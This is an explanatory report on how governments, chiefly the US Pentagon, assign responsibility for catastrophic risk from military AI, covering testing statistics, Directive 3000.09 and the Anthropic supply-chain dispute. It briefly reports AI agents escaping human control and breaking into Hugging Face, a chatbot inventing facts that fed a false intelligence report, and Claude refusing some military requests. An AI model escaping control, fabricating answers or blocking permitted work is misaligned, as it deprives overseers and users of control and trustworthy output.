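In August 2018, the US Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google who later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, chaired the 15-member commission. Its final report, published in March 2021, was mostly about staying ahead of China, but one chapter dealt with how AI could start or widen a war. The commissioners expected AI to speed up fighting and leave less time to calm a crisis.

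They advised the president to state publicly that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. They also wanted the United States to discuss AI and crisis stability with both countries. They opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because they doubted that Russia or China would comply.

The commission's nuclear advice largely became policy. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and Biden and Xi affirmed the principle in Lima in 2024. The commission was not solely responsible, since few American officers had ever wanted a machine to launch missiles, but this is probably the clearest case of a government adopting a recommendation on catastrophic risk from military AI. The commission had only an advisory role and closed in October 2021.

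In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, the US deputy defence secretary, set up Task Force Lima to study generative AI, which writes text or makes images. The task force worked inside the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which had run the Pentagon's AI policy since 2022. Its members looked for useful applications and for dangers such as invented answers and leaks of sensitive data. Such dangers can matter for catastrophic risk, since the false report about a Chinese ship in 2026 apparently began with an invented answer.

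In December 2024 the Pentagon closed the task force and replaced it with a "rapid capabilities cell", with about $100 million to put the technology into use.

### The "AI-first" strategy of 2026

On 9 January 2026, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, sent senior commanders a memo setting out the current AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The memo set up seven "pace-setting projects", each with one accountable leader. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", which in effect means AI that doesn't quite do what its users intend.

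Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* describes a speech that month in which he announced a "barrier removal SWAT team" with authority to waive some requirements. The barriers he listed included data sharing, contracting, and test and evaluation. He may have been complaining about slow paperwork rather than the tests themselves, but a team created to remove delays has little reason to consider which of them are useful.

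The strategy implies that the worst catastrophe would be losing a war to China, so the danger is Chinese AI and the remedy is to have better AI sooner. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, defended this view in September 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*, he accepted that every technology has risks but called "unilateral disarmament" the wrong approach.

Defeat in a great-power war would count as a catastrophe, and Stanley was answering people who wanted to slow AI development in general. But his argument is weaker against a demand for longer testing, because an army can test its targeting software for another six months without disarming. Having better AI than China also wouldn't help if the war began with a false alarm or a bad intelligence report.

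The Pentagon has adopted AI quickly. Stanley said that perhaps 80,000 people in the department had used AI before its chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, arrived, and that up to two million people a week were now using the platform. In May the CDAO created a GenAI.mil Task Force. Collins (2026) describes it as a 180-day pilot, led by an Air Force captain and an Army captain, that places AI experts in operational units.

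President Trump's own instructions are a little more balanced. His memorandum of 5 June orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI faster. *What Trump's Frontier Models EO & AI National Security Memo Mean* (DeCesare, 2026) explains that it also emphasises security, reliability and human oversight.

### The Pentagon's safety office

The Pentagon has people whose job is to make sure AI is used safely. It adopted ethical principles in 2020 and six tenets of responsible AI in 2021, and in 2022 it listed 64 tasks for carrying them out. *Artificial Intelligence*, a review by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined the results in October 2026.

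Of the 64 tasks, 29 were still incomplete by April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The Responsible AI Division, part of the CDAO, had filled only three of its ten posts by February. A council where the services were supposed to share problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. When it resumed, it still had no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet. Officials said other work had taken priority, including guidance on generative AI.

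The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI in February, or 126 for each of the three people in the division. The services are supposed to do most of the checking themselves, so this ratio overstates the problem. But the division gives them guidance and training, and three people can't do much of either for a department that size.

GAO also surveyed officials responsible for ten AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in operations, and four said their requirements were not aligned with the tenets. Ten projects are too few to represent the department, and some were at an early stage. A team that finds risks may also be doing its job. It is more worrying that three of the ten officials didn't know whether anyone would monitor their systems after deployment.

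The Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, has also moved down the hierarchy. Its chief reported to the deputy secretary until August 2025 and now reports to the undersecretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, whose office also houses the barrier removal team. India's arrangement is similar. In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed the CDAO the "Super Intelligence Office" but did not change its mission, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

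Filling all ten posts would still leave no one responsible for catastrophic risk, because the tenets, like India's ETAI framework, cover individual systems and not how rivals react to them.

### The AI Futures Steering Committee

Three weeks before Hegseth signed his memo, Congress ordered the defence secretary to create an "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee" by 1 April 2026. This order, in Section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for 2026, comes much closer to India's 2018 goal. AGORA, a public database of AI laws, reproduces the text in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025).

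The committee must write a policy on adoption and "risk mitigation" for AI more advanced than any that now exists, including AGI. It must forecast how such AI might develop, assess what America's adversaries are doing, and plan defences against their AI. It must also study how advanced AI would affect commanders, including whether humans could override it. Its strategy must include safeguards that keep "appropriate human decision making", but only "to the extent practical".

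The group is powerful, at least formally. The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, and its members include the second-ranking officer of each service and the undersecretaries for research, intelligence, purchasing and finance. It must meet at least every three months. The deputy secretary must report its findings to Congress and publish the unclassified part by 31 January 2027.

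However, the section provides no funding, does not define AGI, and does not mention nuclear weapons or escalation. US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, has no guaranteed seat, although the secretary can add members.

The committee's authority is also short-lived, ending on 31 December 2027, eleven months after the report is due. The same act calls for a task force on AI "sandboxes", controlled settings in which staff can try out new systems. The task force was also due in April 2026 but can continue until January 2030, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1534 ("Digital sandbox environments for artificial intelligence")* (2025). Congress didn't favour adoption every time, though. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* describes an oversight team that must assess the Pentagon's major AI systems by 2028 and can also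 last until 2030.

It is unclear whether the steering committee has met. If the Pentagon kept to the timetable, the committee had met at least twice by the start of October. Pentagon committees often meet without announcing it, so the lack of news is only weak evidence that this one hasn't met. The report due in January 2027 will be a better test, because the law requires the Pentagon to publish part of it. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, pressed Hegseth on the committee's importance in early March, before the deadline for creating it. *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) shows that his concern was competition with China.

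### The cyber task force and the Super Intelligence Force

In the United States, responsibility is clearest for cyber risk. In spring 2026 General Joshua Rudd, who leads both Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA), created a joint task force on frontier models. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* cites a Politico report, based on three unnamed sources, that the task force will assess how to run commercial models safely on the most secret networks. The task force's main purpose is to deploy them there faster. Models such as Claude Mythos prompted the effort. They can find software flaws faster than the best human hackers, an ability that counted as both a threat and a reason to adopt them.

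For one risk, AI models with advanced hacking abilities, the United States has named both an agency and its tasks. Trump's executive order of 2 June requires the NSA to work with CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, on classified tests that identify such models. National Law Review's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that companies may choose to give the government up to 30 days' access to one of these models before release. Lawfare adds that the 2026 defence act asked the NSA's AI Security Center for guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by other states.

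The Super Intelligence Force, a White House committee with no troops, has a much wider brief. Trump announced it on 4 October 2026 and put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge. The announcement, quoted in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, tasked it with ensuring that "America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and with protecting Americans' interests. In mid-October, *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the group had adopted its charter.

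President Trump's AI task force agreed at its first meeting to deal with risks from cyberattacks, biological threats and "model control and accountability", according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. The last category could cover AI systems that escape human control, as OpenAI's agents did in July. The members decided to commission the president's science advisers to study the risks. They also want a procedure for AI companies to warn the government about breaches and hacks. According to the White House, they discussed no new laws or rules.

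The force has 120 days to report to Trump. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Hegseth as a member and Michael as a vice chair. Michael therefore helps lead the government's main group on AI risk, while also supervising the Pentagon's AI office and housing the team that removes obstacles to its work. This could be useful because he can act on the group's findings, but it also gives him little independence from the programmes he might need to slow down.

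Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the force has no lasting strategy with congressional backing. Its agenda also seems mostly civilian, since the reported topics include banks, energy, farming, transport and water. Neither account mentions nuclear command or accidental war. The White House has released little about the charter, which may cover military dangers that the press has not reported.

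### Britain's strategy and the missing panel

Britain's Ministry of Defence warned in its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022 that AI could speed up conflict and make miscalculation more likely. It also promised that Britain's nuclear weapons would remain under human political control, however the country used AI in its strategic systems. That control rests with the prime minister, who alone can authorise a British nuclear strike.

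Nobody has such clear responsibility for escalation in general. The ministry gave policy to its Defence AI and Autonomy Unit and much of the practical work to a new Defence AI Centre, but it did not specifically assign escalation to either. An ethics advisory panel of outside experts could comment on the ministry's approach but could not make decisions.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, proposed that the ministry also set up a panel on extreme risks. The panel could have asked questions that no single project team has much reason to ask, such as whether a new system for tracking submarines would make another country's nuclear forces less secure. It is unclear whether the ministry ever created one.

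Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Policies for Defense and Security*, also find that the British strategy leaves roles unclear. They argue that much of it describes future action without explaining how to carry it out, especially on accountability. They compared six countries for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), which asks states in its own draft guidelines to define who is responsible for what.

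Their study should be read with some caution because it is preliminary work by student fellows. It says the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi was about autonomous weapons, when it was about nuclear weapons. But its criticism of the British strategy is consistent with the strategy's text.

The ministry has since set more precise rules for individual systems. A November 2024 directive, JSP 936, requires each main part of the ministry to appoint a senior officer for responsible AI. These officers have some ownership of the risk, since they can ask whether a system is reliable and lawful and who answers for it. But their duties cover only the ministry's own projects.

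The UK's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 called for a "digital targeting web", a network connecting sensors with weapons, by 2027, and the government promised more than £1 billion for it and related work. A faster link between sensors and weapons could leave less time to catch a mistake. Officials may well have studied this risk, but the public plan sets no deadline for showing that the network would be safe in a crisis.

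Britain also has the AI Security Institute, part of the government's science department, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. It has staff, money and a clear task, so Britain does have a body responsible for some extreme AI risks, but that responsibility doesn't cover how the armed forces use AI.

### China, Russia, France and Canada

China has not published a defence AI strategy like the British or American ones. Its most useful official text on the subject is a position paper that Chinese diplomats submitted to UN talks on conventional weapons in December 2021. They warned that military AI could lead to miscalculation and escalation, and upset the strategic balance. They also asked states, especially major powers, not to seek absolute military advantage through AI, and said that weapons should remain under human control.

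This describes the danger of escalation better than most defence strategies do. But the paper assigns no task to any Chinese office, and it reads mainly as advice to other countries, presumably the United States above all. Chinese practice is harder to judge. Grantland and colleagues report that Chinese military engineers have trained AI to coordinate drone swarms and ground robots called "robot wolves", and that the state-owned arms company Norinco unveiled a combat vehicle running on DeepSeek's AI in 2025. According to a Brookings report they cite, outsiders can't assess with high confidence how mature such weapons are.

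China may still be following its own principles, because a human could control a swarm. But China has published no rule on how much control is enough, and foreign governments can't inspect the software.

Russia's defence ministry approved a concept for AI in weapons in 2022 and set up an AI department the same year. At the UN, Russian diplomats have argued that the existing laws of war are sufficient, which treats the problem mainly as one of lawful use. The war in Ukraine is better evidence of how Russia uses AI in practice. Grantland and colleagues describe three narrow tools: Glaz extracts coordinates from drone video, Groza calculates artillery fire, and ZOV Maps shows units their own location. Any of these could contribute to a wrongful strike, but they are very different from the nuclear command systems in which an error could be catastrophic. Russia publishes very little about AI in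 those systems.

Russian officials have also admitted to being about one and a half to two years behind Ukraine in using drones with command software. Knowing it is behind gives an army at war a strong reason to cut testing short, but this is an inference about incentives, not evidence that Russia has done so.

A French defence ministry task force argued in 2019 that failing to adopt AI would mean missing a technological turning point and losing an operational advantage. The ministry also created an ethics committee, which in 2021 advised against fully autonomous lethal weapons. France has said it will not develop them. This limit is clearer than anything in the American strategy, but it only covers whether a human or a machine decides to kill and does not address how a war might escalate.

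In 2024 France put a new agency, AMIAD, in charge of adopting and coordinating military AI. Grantland and colleagues report that France plans to invest €2 billion in defence AI by 2030. They warn of errors and over-reliance on software in battle, particularly where France has not clearly specified its testing and oversight standards. The ethics committee can advise on these problems, but AMIAD builds and buys the systems.

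Canada's defence department and armed forces published a joint AI strategy in 2024 that aims to make them "AI-enabled" by 2030. It emphasises the dangers of falling behind allies and adversaries and of using systems that are unsafe or that people can't trust. Nuclear war is also relevant to Canadian planning, even though Canada has no nuclear weapons, because Canada and the United States jointly run NORAD, the command that watches for air and missile attacks on North America. Canadian officers can therefore help to produce a warning on which an American president acts, and an AI error in that work could matter as much as one made in Washington.

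### Does anyone own the risk?

The table sets out the answers to the five questions. It covers only what governments have made public.

| Text or body | Risk named | Whose AI | Responsible body | Main duty | Money or deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, 2018 goals and 2019 order | "Catastrophic risk", undefined | Unclear | None for this goal; a council reviews safe use | Review safety in general | 400 crore rupees a year for AI, with no share reserved for risk |
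| US commission, 2021 | Faster wars, escalation, loss of human control over nuclear use | America's and its rivals' | President and departments, if they took the advice | Promise human control; talk to Russia and China | The commission closed in 2021 |
| US strategy, January 2026 | Falling behind | Rivals' | Project leaders and the AI office | Put AI into use faster | Deadlines for adoption |
| US AI Futures Steering Committee | Misuse of advanced AI, loss of human control, adversaries' AI | Both | Deputy secretary and vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Write policy and strategy | Report by 31 January 2027; no money in the section |
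| US Super Intelligence Force | Cyber, biological and model-control risks | Mainly companies' | White House group under the intelligence director | Study risks; arrange warnings from companies | Report within 120 days |
| UK strategy, 2022 | Miscalculation, escalation, loss of control over nuclear weapons | Both | Prime minister for nuclear use; unclear for the rest | Keep nuclear weapons under human control | None specific to escalation |
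| China, 2021 paper | Miscalculation, escalation, an upset strategic balance | All states', especially major powers' | None | Show restraint; keep human control | None |
| Russia, 2022 concept and UN statements | Mainly unlawful use | Not specified | Defence ministry | Develop AI within existing law | Not public |
| France, 2019 report and later policy | Falling behind; machines that decide to kill | Both | AMIAD for adoption; ethics committee for advice | Adopt AI without fully autonomous lethal weapons | €2 billion planned by 2030, for defence AI in general |
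| Canada, 2024 strategy | Falling behind; unsafe or untrusted systems | Both | Defence department and armed forces | Adopt AI safely | "AI-enabled" by 2030 |

Critics often complain that these plans assign AI adoption to named bodies with budgets but make no one responsible for catastrophic risk. They are mostly right about adoption. France has an agency and €2 billion for it, Britain has a date for its targeting network, and each of Hegseth's projects has a leader. Exceptions include the GenAI.mil Task Force, which began as a six-month pilot under two captains.

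Governments have assigned responsibility for some catastrophic risks, so the complaint about risk is too sweeping. The NSA has to identify models with dangerous hacking abilities, and Britain's AI Security Institute tests for several extreme dangers. The steering committee, which has senior leaders, must report by a set date on AI more advanced than any now in use. The Super Intelligence Force has taken on biological threats. In several governments, the most senior leaders are also responsible for human control over nuclear launch.

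Most of these owners have less power than the bodies in charge of adopting AI. They can test, study and advise, but they generally can't stop a military project. Several must also promote AI while examining its dangers. The steering committee's first duty covers both adoption and risk mitigation, and Trump told the Super Intelligence Force to keep America in the lead.

Some experts doubt that safety needs a separate owner. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". This view has considerable merit, because commanders have every reason to want drones that recognise their targets, and an office of three people is easy to ignore. Making safety part of every project could achieve more than adding a fourth person to that office.

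The argument works for faults that also make a weapon worse at its job, but it doesn't cover a weapon that is dangerous because it works well, such as software that can find all of a rival's missile launchers. No project manager would report that as a defect. None of the bodies in the table has a published duty to check whether a new system would give a rival a reason to strike first, though nuclear commands may check this in secret.

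The 2021 commission looked at both sides of a crisis, as did China's diplomats that year. Neither group could change the design of a weapon, because the commissioners could only make recommendations and the diplomats were writing for a conference in Geneva.

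## Who can hold a defence ministry to safety limits on AI?

Most of the bodies that governments have created to study extreme AI risk can't stop a military project. In the United States, a few groups can at least try: senior officials whose approval is required for autonomous weapons, companies that can refuse to supply a model, judges, and members of Congress who control the money.

### How Directive 3000.09 works

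The U.S. Department of Defense's main rule on autonomous weapons is *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which it first issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon much as this account does. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has picked. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank doesn't, so a drone sent to destroy any tank of that model is autonomous.

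Three people normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before the Pentagon starts formal development: the undersecretary for policy, the undersecretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design keeps attacks within the time and area the commander intended, that it accounts for risks to people and things that aren't targets, and that a test plan and a preliminary legal review exist. The weapon needs approval again before the forces field it, with the undersecretary for acquisition replacing the undersecretary for research and engineering. If the algorithms, the mission or the enemy's expected countermeasures change substantially, the approval process starts over.

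Many systems don't need this senior review, and the directive doesn't apply to some at all.

| System | Senior review? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that searches an area and attacks any tank it finds | Yes, twice | The software selects the targets |
| Missile that homes in on a tank an operator chose | No | Semi-autonomous |
| Supervised gun that shoots down missiles aimed at a crewed base | No | Local defence against objects, not people |
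| Autonomous jammer that disables enemy equipment | No | Neither lethal nor physically destructive |
| Program that attacks enemy networks by itself | Directive doesn't apply | Cyber |
| Software that recommends targets to a commander | Directive presumably doesn't apply | Not itself a weapon system |

The testing rules cover semi-autonomous weapons too. Testers must try a weapon in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour. They must also show that engineers can reprogram an AI system quickly. After later changes, the software must be tested again to confirm that critical safety features still work.

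For catastrophic risk, the exclusions matter more than the reviews. The chatbot that misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo was not a weapon, and neither is software that classifies missile launches for a nuclear command. Such systems don't have to pass this two-stage review, though other Pentagon rules apply to them. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that the definitions need an update because people still can't agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

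### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive never defines "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) and the Arms Control Association criticised the Pentagon for leaving the phrase as vague in 2023 as it had been in 2012.

The phrase does not mean that a human must approve each attack, though people often assume it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained before the 2023 rewrite that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop", and this is still true of the new text.

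The judgement can therefore come before the attack. An officer who knows that a valley contains enemy tanks and no civilians might release a drone to search it for half an hour, and the reviewers could decide that this was enough judgement. Releasing the same drone over a town would be harder to justify. Some flexibility makes sense, because nobody has time to approve each shot from a gun that stops incoming missiles. But the reviewers decide in private what is appropriate, so an outsider would find it very hard to show that they had broken the rule.

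### Has the Pentagon loosened the rule?

The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The Pentagon doesn't appear to have announced any waivers in 2025 or 2026, but the directive doesn't require it to. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic complained of the 2023 text that there was little transparency about the process.

The directive may soon change, or may already have changed. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report, says that President Trump's national security memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. That deadline passed in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

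The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without telling the public, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries the Bloomberg report. The new text anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that future wars may require completely autonomous systems, but it warns that relying on AI alone would raise serious moral and legal problems. A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That can be consistent with the doctrine, since the doctrine describes the future and a new weapon would still need approval under the directive unless it was exempt or had a waiver.

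Approval is also getting faster for some weapons. On 28 September Hegseth signed a memo on anti-drone defences. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should finish their weapon reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need, and that the services may not repeat a safety review unless a material change creates new risk. If tests point to low or manageable risk, officials will give interim approval while the paperwork continues. The memo does not explicitly waive Directive 3000.09, and many anti-drone weapons would be exempt from senior review anyway because they defend bases and vehicles against objects. Avoiding duplicate reviews is sensible, but deciding what counts as a material change is risky because a small software update can alter what a weapon recognises.

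In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent testing office to shrink to 46 staff, roughly half its previous size. The directive relies on this office for its standards.

### Why a perfect test record proves so little

Even a well-staffed office would struggle to show that an AI weapon is safe. Suppose the weapon fails with probability p each time someone uses it. The chance that it passes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the worst failure rate that is still plausible after a perfect record, set that chance at 5 per cent:

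(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 3,000 trials of a weapon without a failure, a tester can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000, a result statisticians call the rule of three. If the armed forces then used the weapon 50,000 times in a war, the perfect test record would be consistent with about 50 expected failures.

Engineers who build emergency shutdown equipment work to "safety integrity levels", each of which limits the chance that the equipment fails when needed. The levels below come from *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025), and the number of trials is calculated using the rule of three.

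| Safety integrity level | Failure rate must be below | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | About 30 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |

A single failure raises the number of trials required for level 3 to about 4,700. For an error that could set off a nuclear crisis, even a rate of 1 in 10,000 may be far too high. Showing a rate below one in a million would take three million trials.

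The rule also holds only if the trials resemble the war. Suppose the testers never thought of 1 per cent of battlefield situations, and the weapon fails in a tenth of them. Its true failure rate is then at least 1 in 1,000, no matter how many ordinary trials it has passed. An enemy who discovers the weakness will create such situations on purpose. If they come to make up half of all encounters, the weapon will fail about once in 20 uses.

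Updates cause another difficulty, because evidence about the old version of a model applies to the new one only if the two behave alike. With a large neural network, nobody can be sure of that without testing again. If a supplier updated its model every month, the testers would have a month to run each set of 3,000 trials. The directive requires tests after changes but leaves much of the detail to the testing office.

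Weapons also interact with each other. An army with 20 types of autonomous system has 190 possible pairs, and running 3,000 trials on each pair would take 570,000 trials. Testing larger combinations would take far more, and testers cannot include a rival's secret systems, which are the most likely to start a flash war.

Testers have partial answers to these problems. They can run millions of trials in simulation, although a simulated enemy is only as clever as the people who programmed it. They can also limit the damage from a failure instead of trying to prove that failures are rare. The directive does this by requiring a weapon to finish its attack within set limits of time and area, or else to stop or get an operator's input. Similarly, a drone that runs out of fuel after 15 minutes can make only a limited number of mistakes. This approach works much less well for systems that give advice,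 because geographic limits cannot contain the effects of a false warning of nuclear attack.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

If the ministry can't prove that a system is safe enough, the company that built it may refuse to allow certain uses. Anthropic did this and lost most of its military business.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted suppliers to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic argued that today's frontier models aren't reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human, according to PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a conservative commentary that sides with the Pentagon. After talks failed in February 2026, Hegseth announced that he would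 label the company a supply chain risk, and he formally did so on 3 March.

The label prevents Pentagon contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic is reportedly the first American company to receive it (Thubron, *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*). The government relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

One of the laws defines a supply chain risk mainly as an adversary that might sabotage a system. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had applied this law illegally. She found that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising them and had no real basis for expecting sabotage, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

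The other law is broader and covers anyone who could disrupt or manipulate a system. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the Pentagon's use of it by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges accepted that Anthropic might have good intentions, but thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company, which builds restrictions into Claude, would change the model to block a task the military considered necessary. PJ Media reports that Claude had already refused some requests involving threat assessments and classified documents.

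In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson objected that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk. This seems the better reading of what Anthropic did, since it stated its restrictions in contract negotiations, while a saboteur would normally hide his plans. The majority's practical worry is harder to dismiss, because an openly stated restriction can stop software from working in the middle of an operation just as a secret one can.

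On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, it claimed that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 18 November the administration opposed a rehearing (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to one, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court agrees, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, though other government agencies may still use it.

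### OpenAI's similar limits

OpenAI published its national security principles on 8 July 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's Pentagon contracts prohibit using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons or for "high-stakes automated decisions". The company says its role is to help inform decisions, "not make them alone", and it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses.

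OpenAI lists more limits than Anthropic, yet it still works for the Pentagon. It is unclear why the department accepts limits from OpenAI that it treated as a security risk in Anthropic's case. OpenAI's wording may allow the military to do more. A model that only proposes targets arguably doesn't "direct" a weapon, and a decision that an officer approves in ten seconds is arguably not automated. Hostility towards Anthropic may also have contributed, if Judge Lin was right about the government's motives.

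Neither company's limits would have prevented the incident with the Chinese ship, because humans made every decision after the chatbot's wrong answer. The stated limits also don't rule out software that helps track a rival's submarines. They deal with privacy and with who decides to fire a weapon, so they overlap only partly with catastrophic risk.

### Should a supplier be able to say no?

One argument for letting elected governments decide is that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. If each supplier can write its own rules of war, the armed forces end up with several sets of rules, and a company could one day use the same power for worse reasons than safety. Foretek (2026) reports in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that an "America First" think tank took the Pentagon's side in court and cited Anthropic's own warnings about how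 dangerous frontier models are. If the technology is that powerful, the think tank is right to ask who should control it.

However, 17 former national security officials from administrations of both parties argued that punishing Anthropic would discourage other developers from building in safeguards. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their complaint that the Pentagon reached its "conclusion first" and found reasons later. They also pointed out that the Pentagon still wanted Claude Mythos for its hacking abilities, so excluding the company could deprive the country of a useful tool.

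The democratic argument depends on what "lawful" means. No American law bans autonomous weapons outright, and Directive 3000.09 is a policy that the department can rewrite or waive. "All lawful uses" therefore comes close to meaning "all uses the department approves", as long as those uses respect the laws of war and citizens' constitutional rights. If Congress had debated autonomous weapons and set limits, a supplier that insisted on stricter limits would have a much weaker case.

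Suppliers know things that officials don't, such as how often a model invents facts, so a supplier's warning about reliability deserves attention. A supplier may also refuse a job. It is more troubling if a supplier can change a model during a war. A fair contract would probably require the supplier to state its restrictions beforehand and give notice before changing them.

Supplier refusal is a weak safeguard against catastrophe, though, because the customer can buy from another company. According to court filings from June 2026, the military also ran a government version of Grok, xAI's model, inside Maven during the war with Iran. One company's refusal delays the Pentagon only until another model is good enough. Legislation of the kind OpenAI says it supports would bind every supplier, but lawmakers would first have to write it.

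### Have AI companies lowered the safety threshold?

Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, don't trust AI companies to set limits at all. They argue that the companies' language about risk has already made military AI less safe.

Khlaaf and Myers West begin their argument with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis. In Starr's scheme, society decides how much risk it will tolerate, and engineers then show whether a machine stays below that threshold. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Nobody has set such a threshold for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West think AI companies and safety organisations have filled the gap with their own ideas, a practice the two writers call "safety revisionism".

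They give the "safety case" as an example. In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular job. AI developers have used the term for claims that a model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without defining catastrophe or giving a failure rate. Developers also test general abilities, such as solving puzzles, but the results are weak evidence of how often a model would mistranslate an intercepted call in Arabic. An official who sees the familiar words may approve a system that has only "a veneer of safety". Talk of an arms race with China then makes the lack of relevant tests seem an acceptable risk.

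There doesn't seem to be a published reply, but a good one would be that general tests and traditional safety engineering serve different purposes. An engineer can calculate how often a valve will stick because the valve has one function, but a frontier model has thousands of possible uses, including some its owner never intended. Somebody has to find out whether the model can break into a power grid before anyone decides where to install it. Khlaaf and Myers West concede that such evaluations can be constructive if people apply systematic safety thinking to them. They call many of the feared abilities speculative, a claim that was easier to defend in 2025, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

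The old standards also remain in force, since Directive 3000.09 still requires weapon designers to follow Military Standard 882E, the Pentagon's long-standing method for finding and reducing hazards. The Anthropic dispute also fits their theory badly, because a company that often talks about extreme risk wanted a stricter limit than the ministry did. They also describe the nuclear age too favourably. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which went through most of the steps needed to explode. The government kept the details secret for decades, so the public had no say in whether that risk was acceptable.

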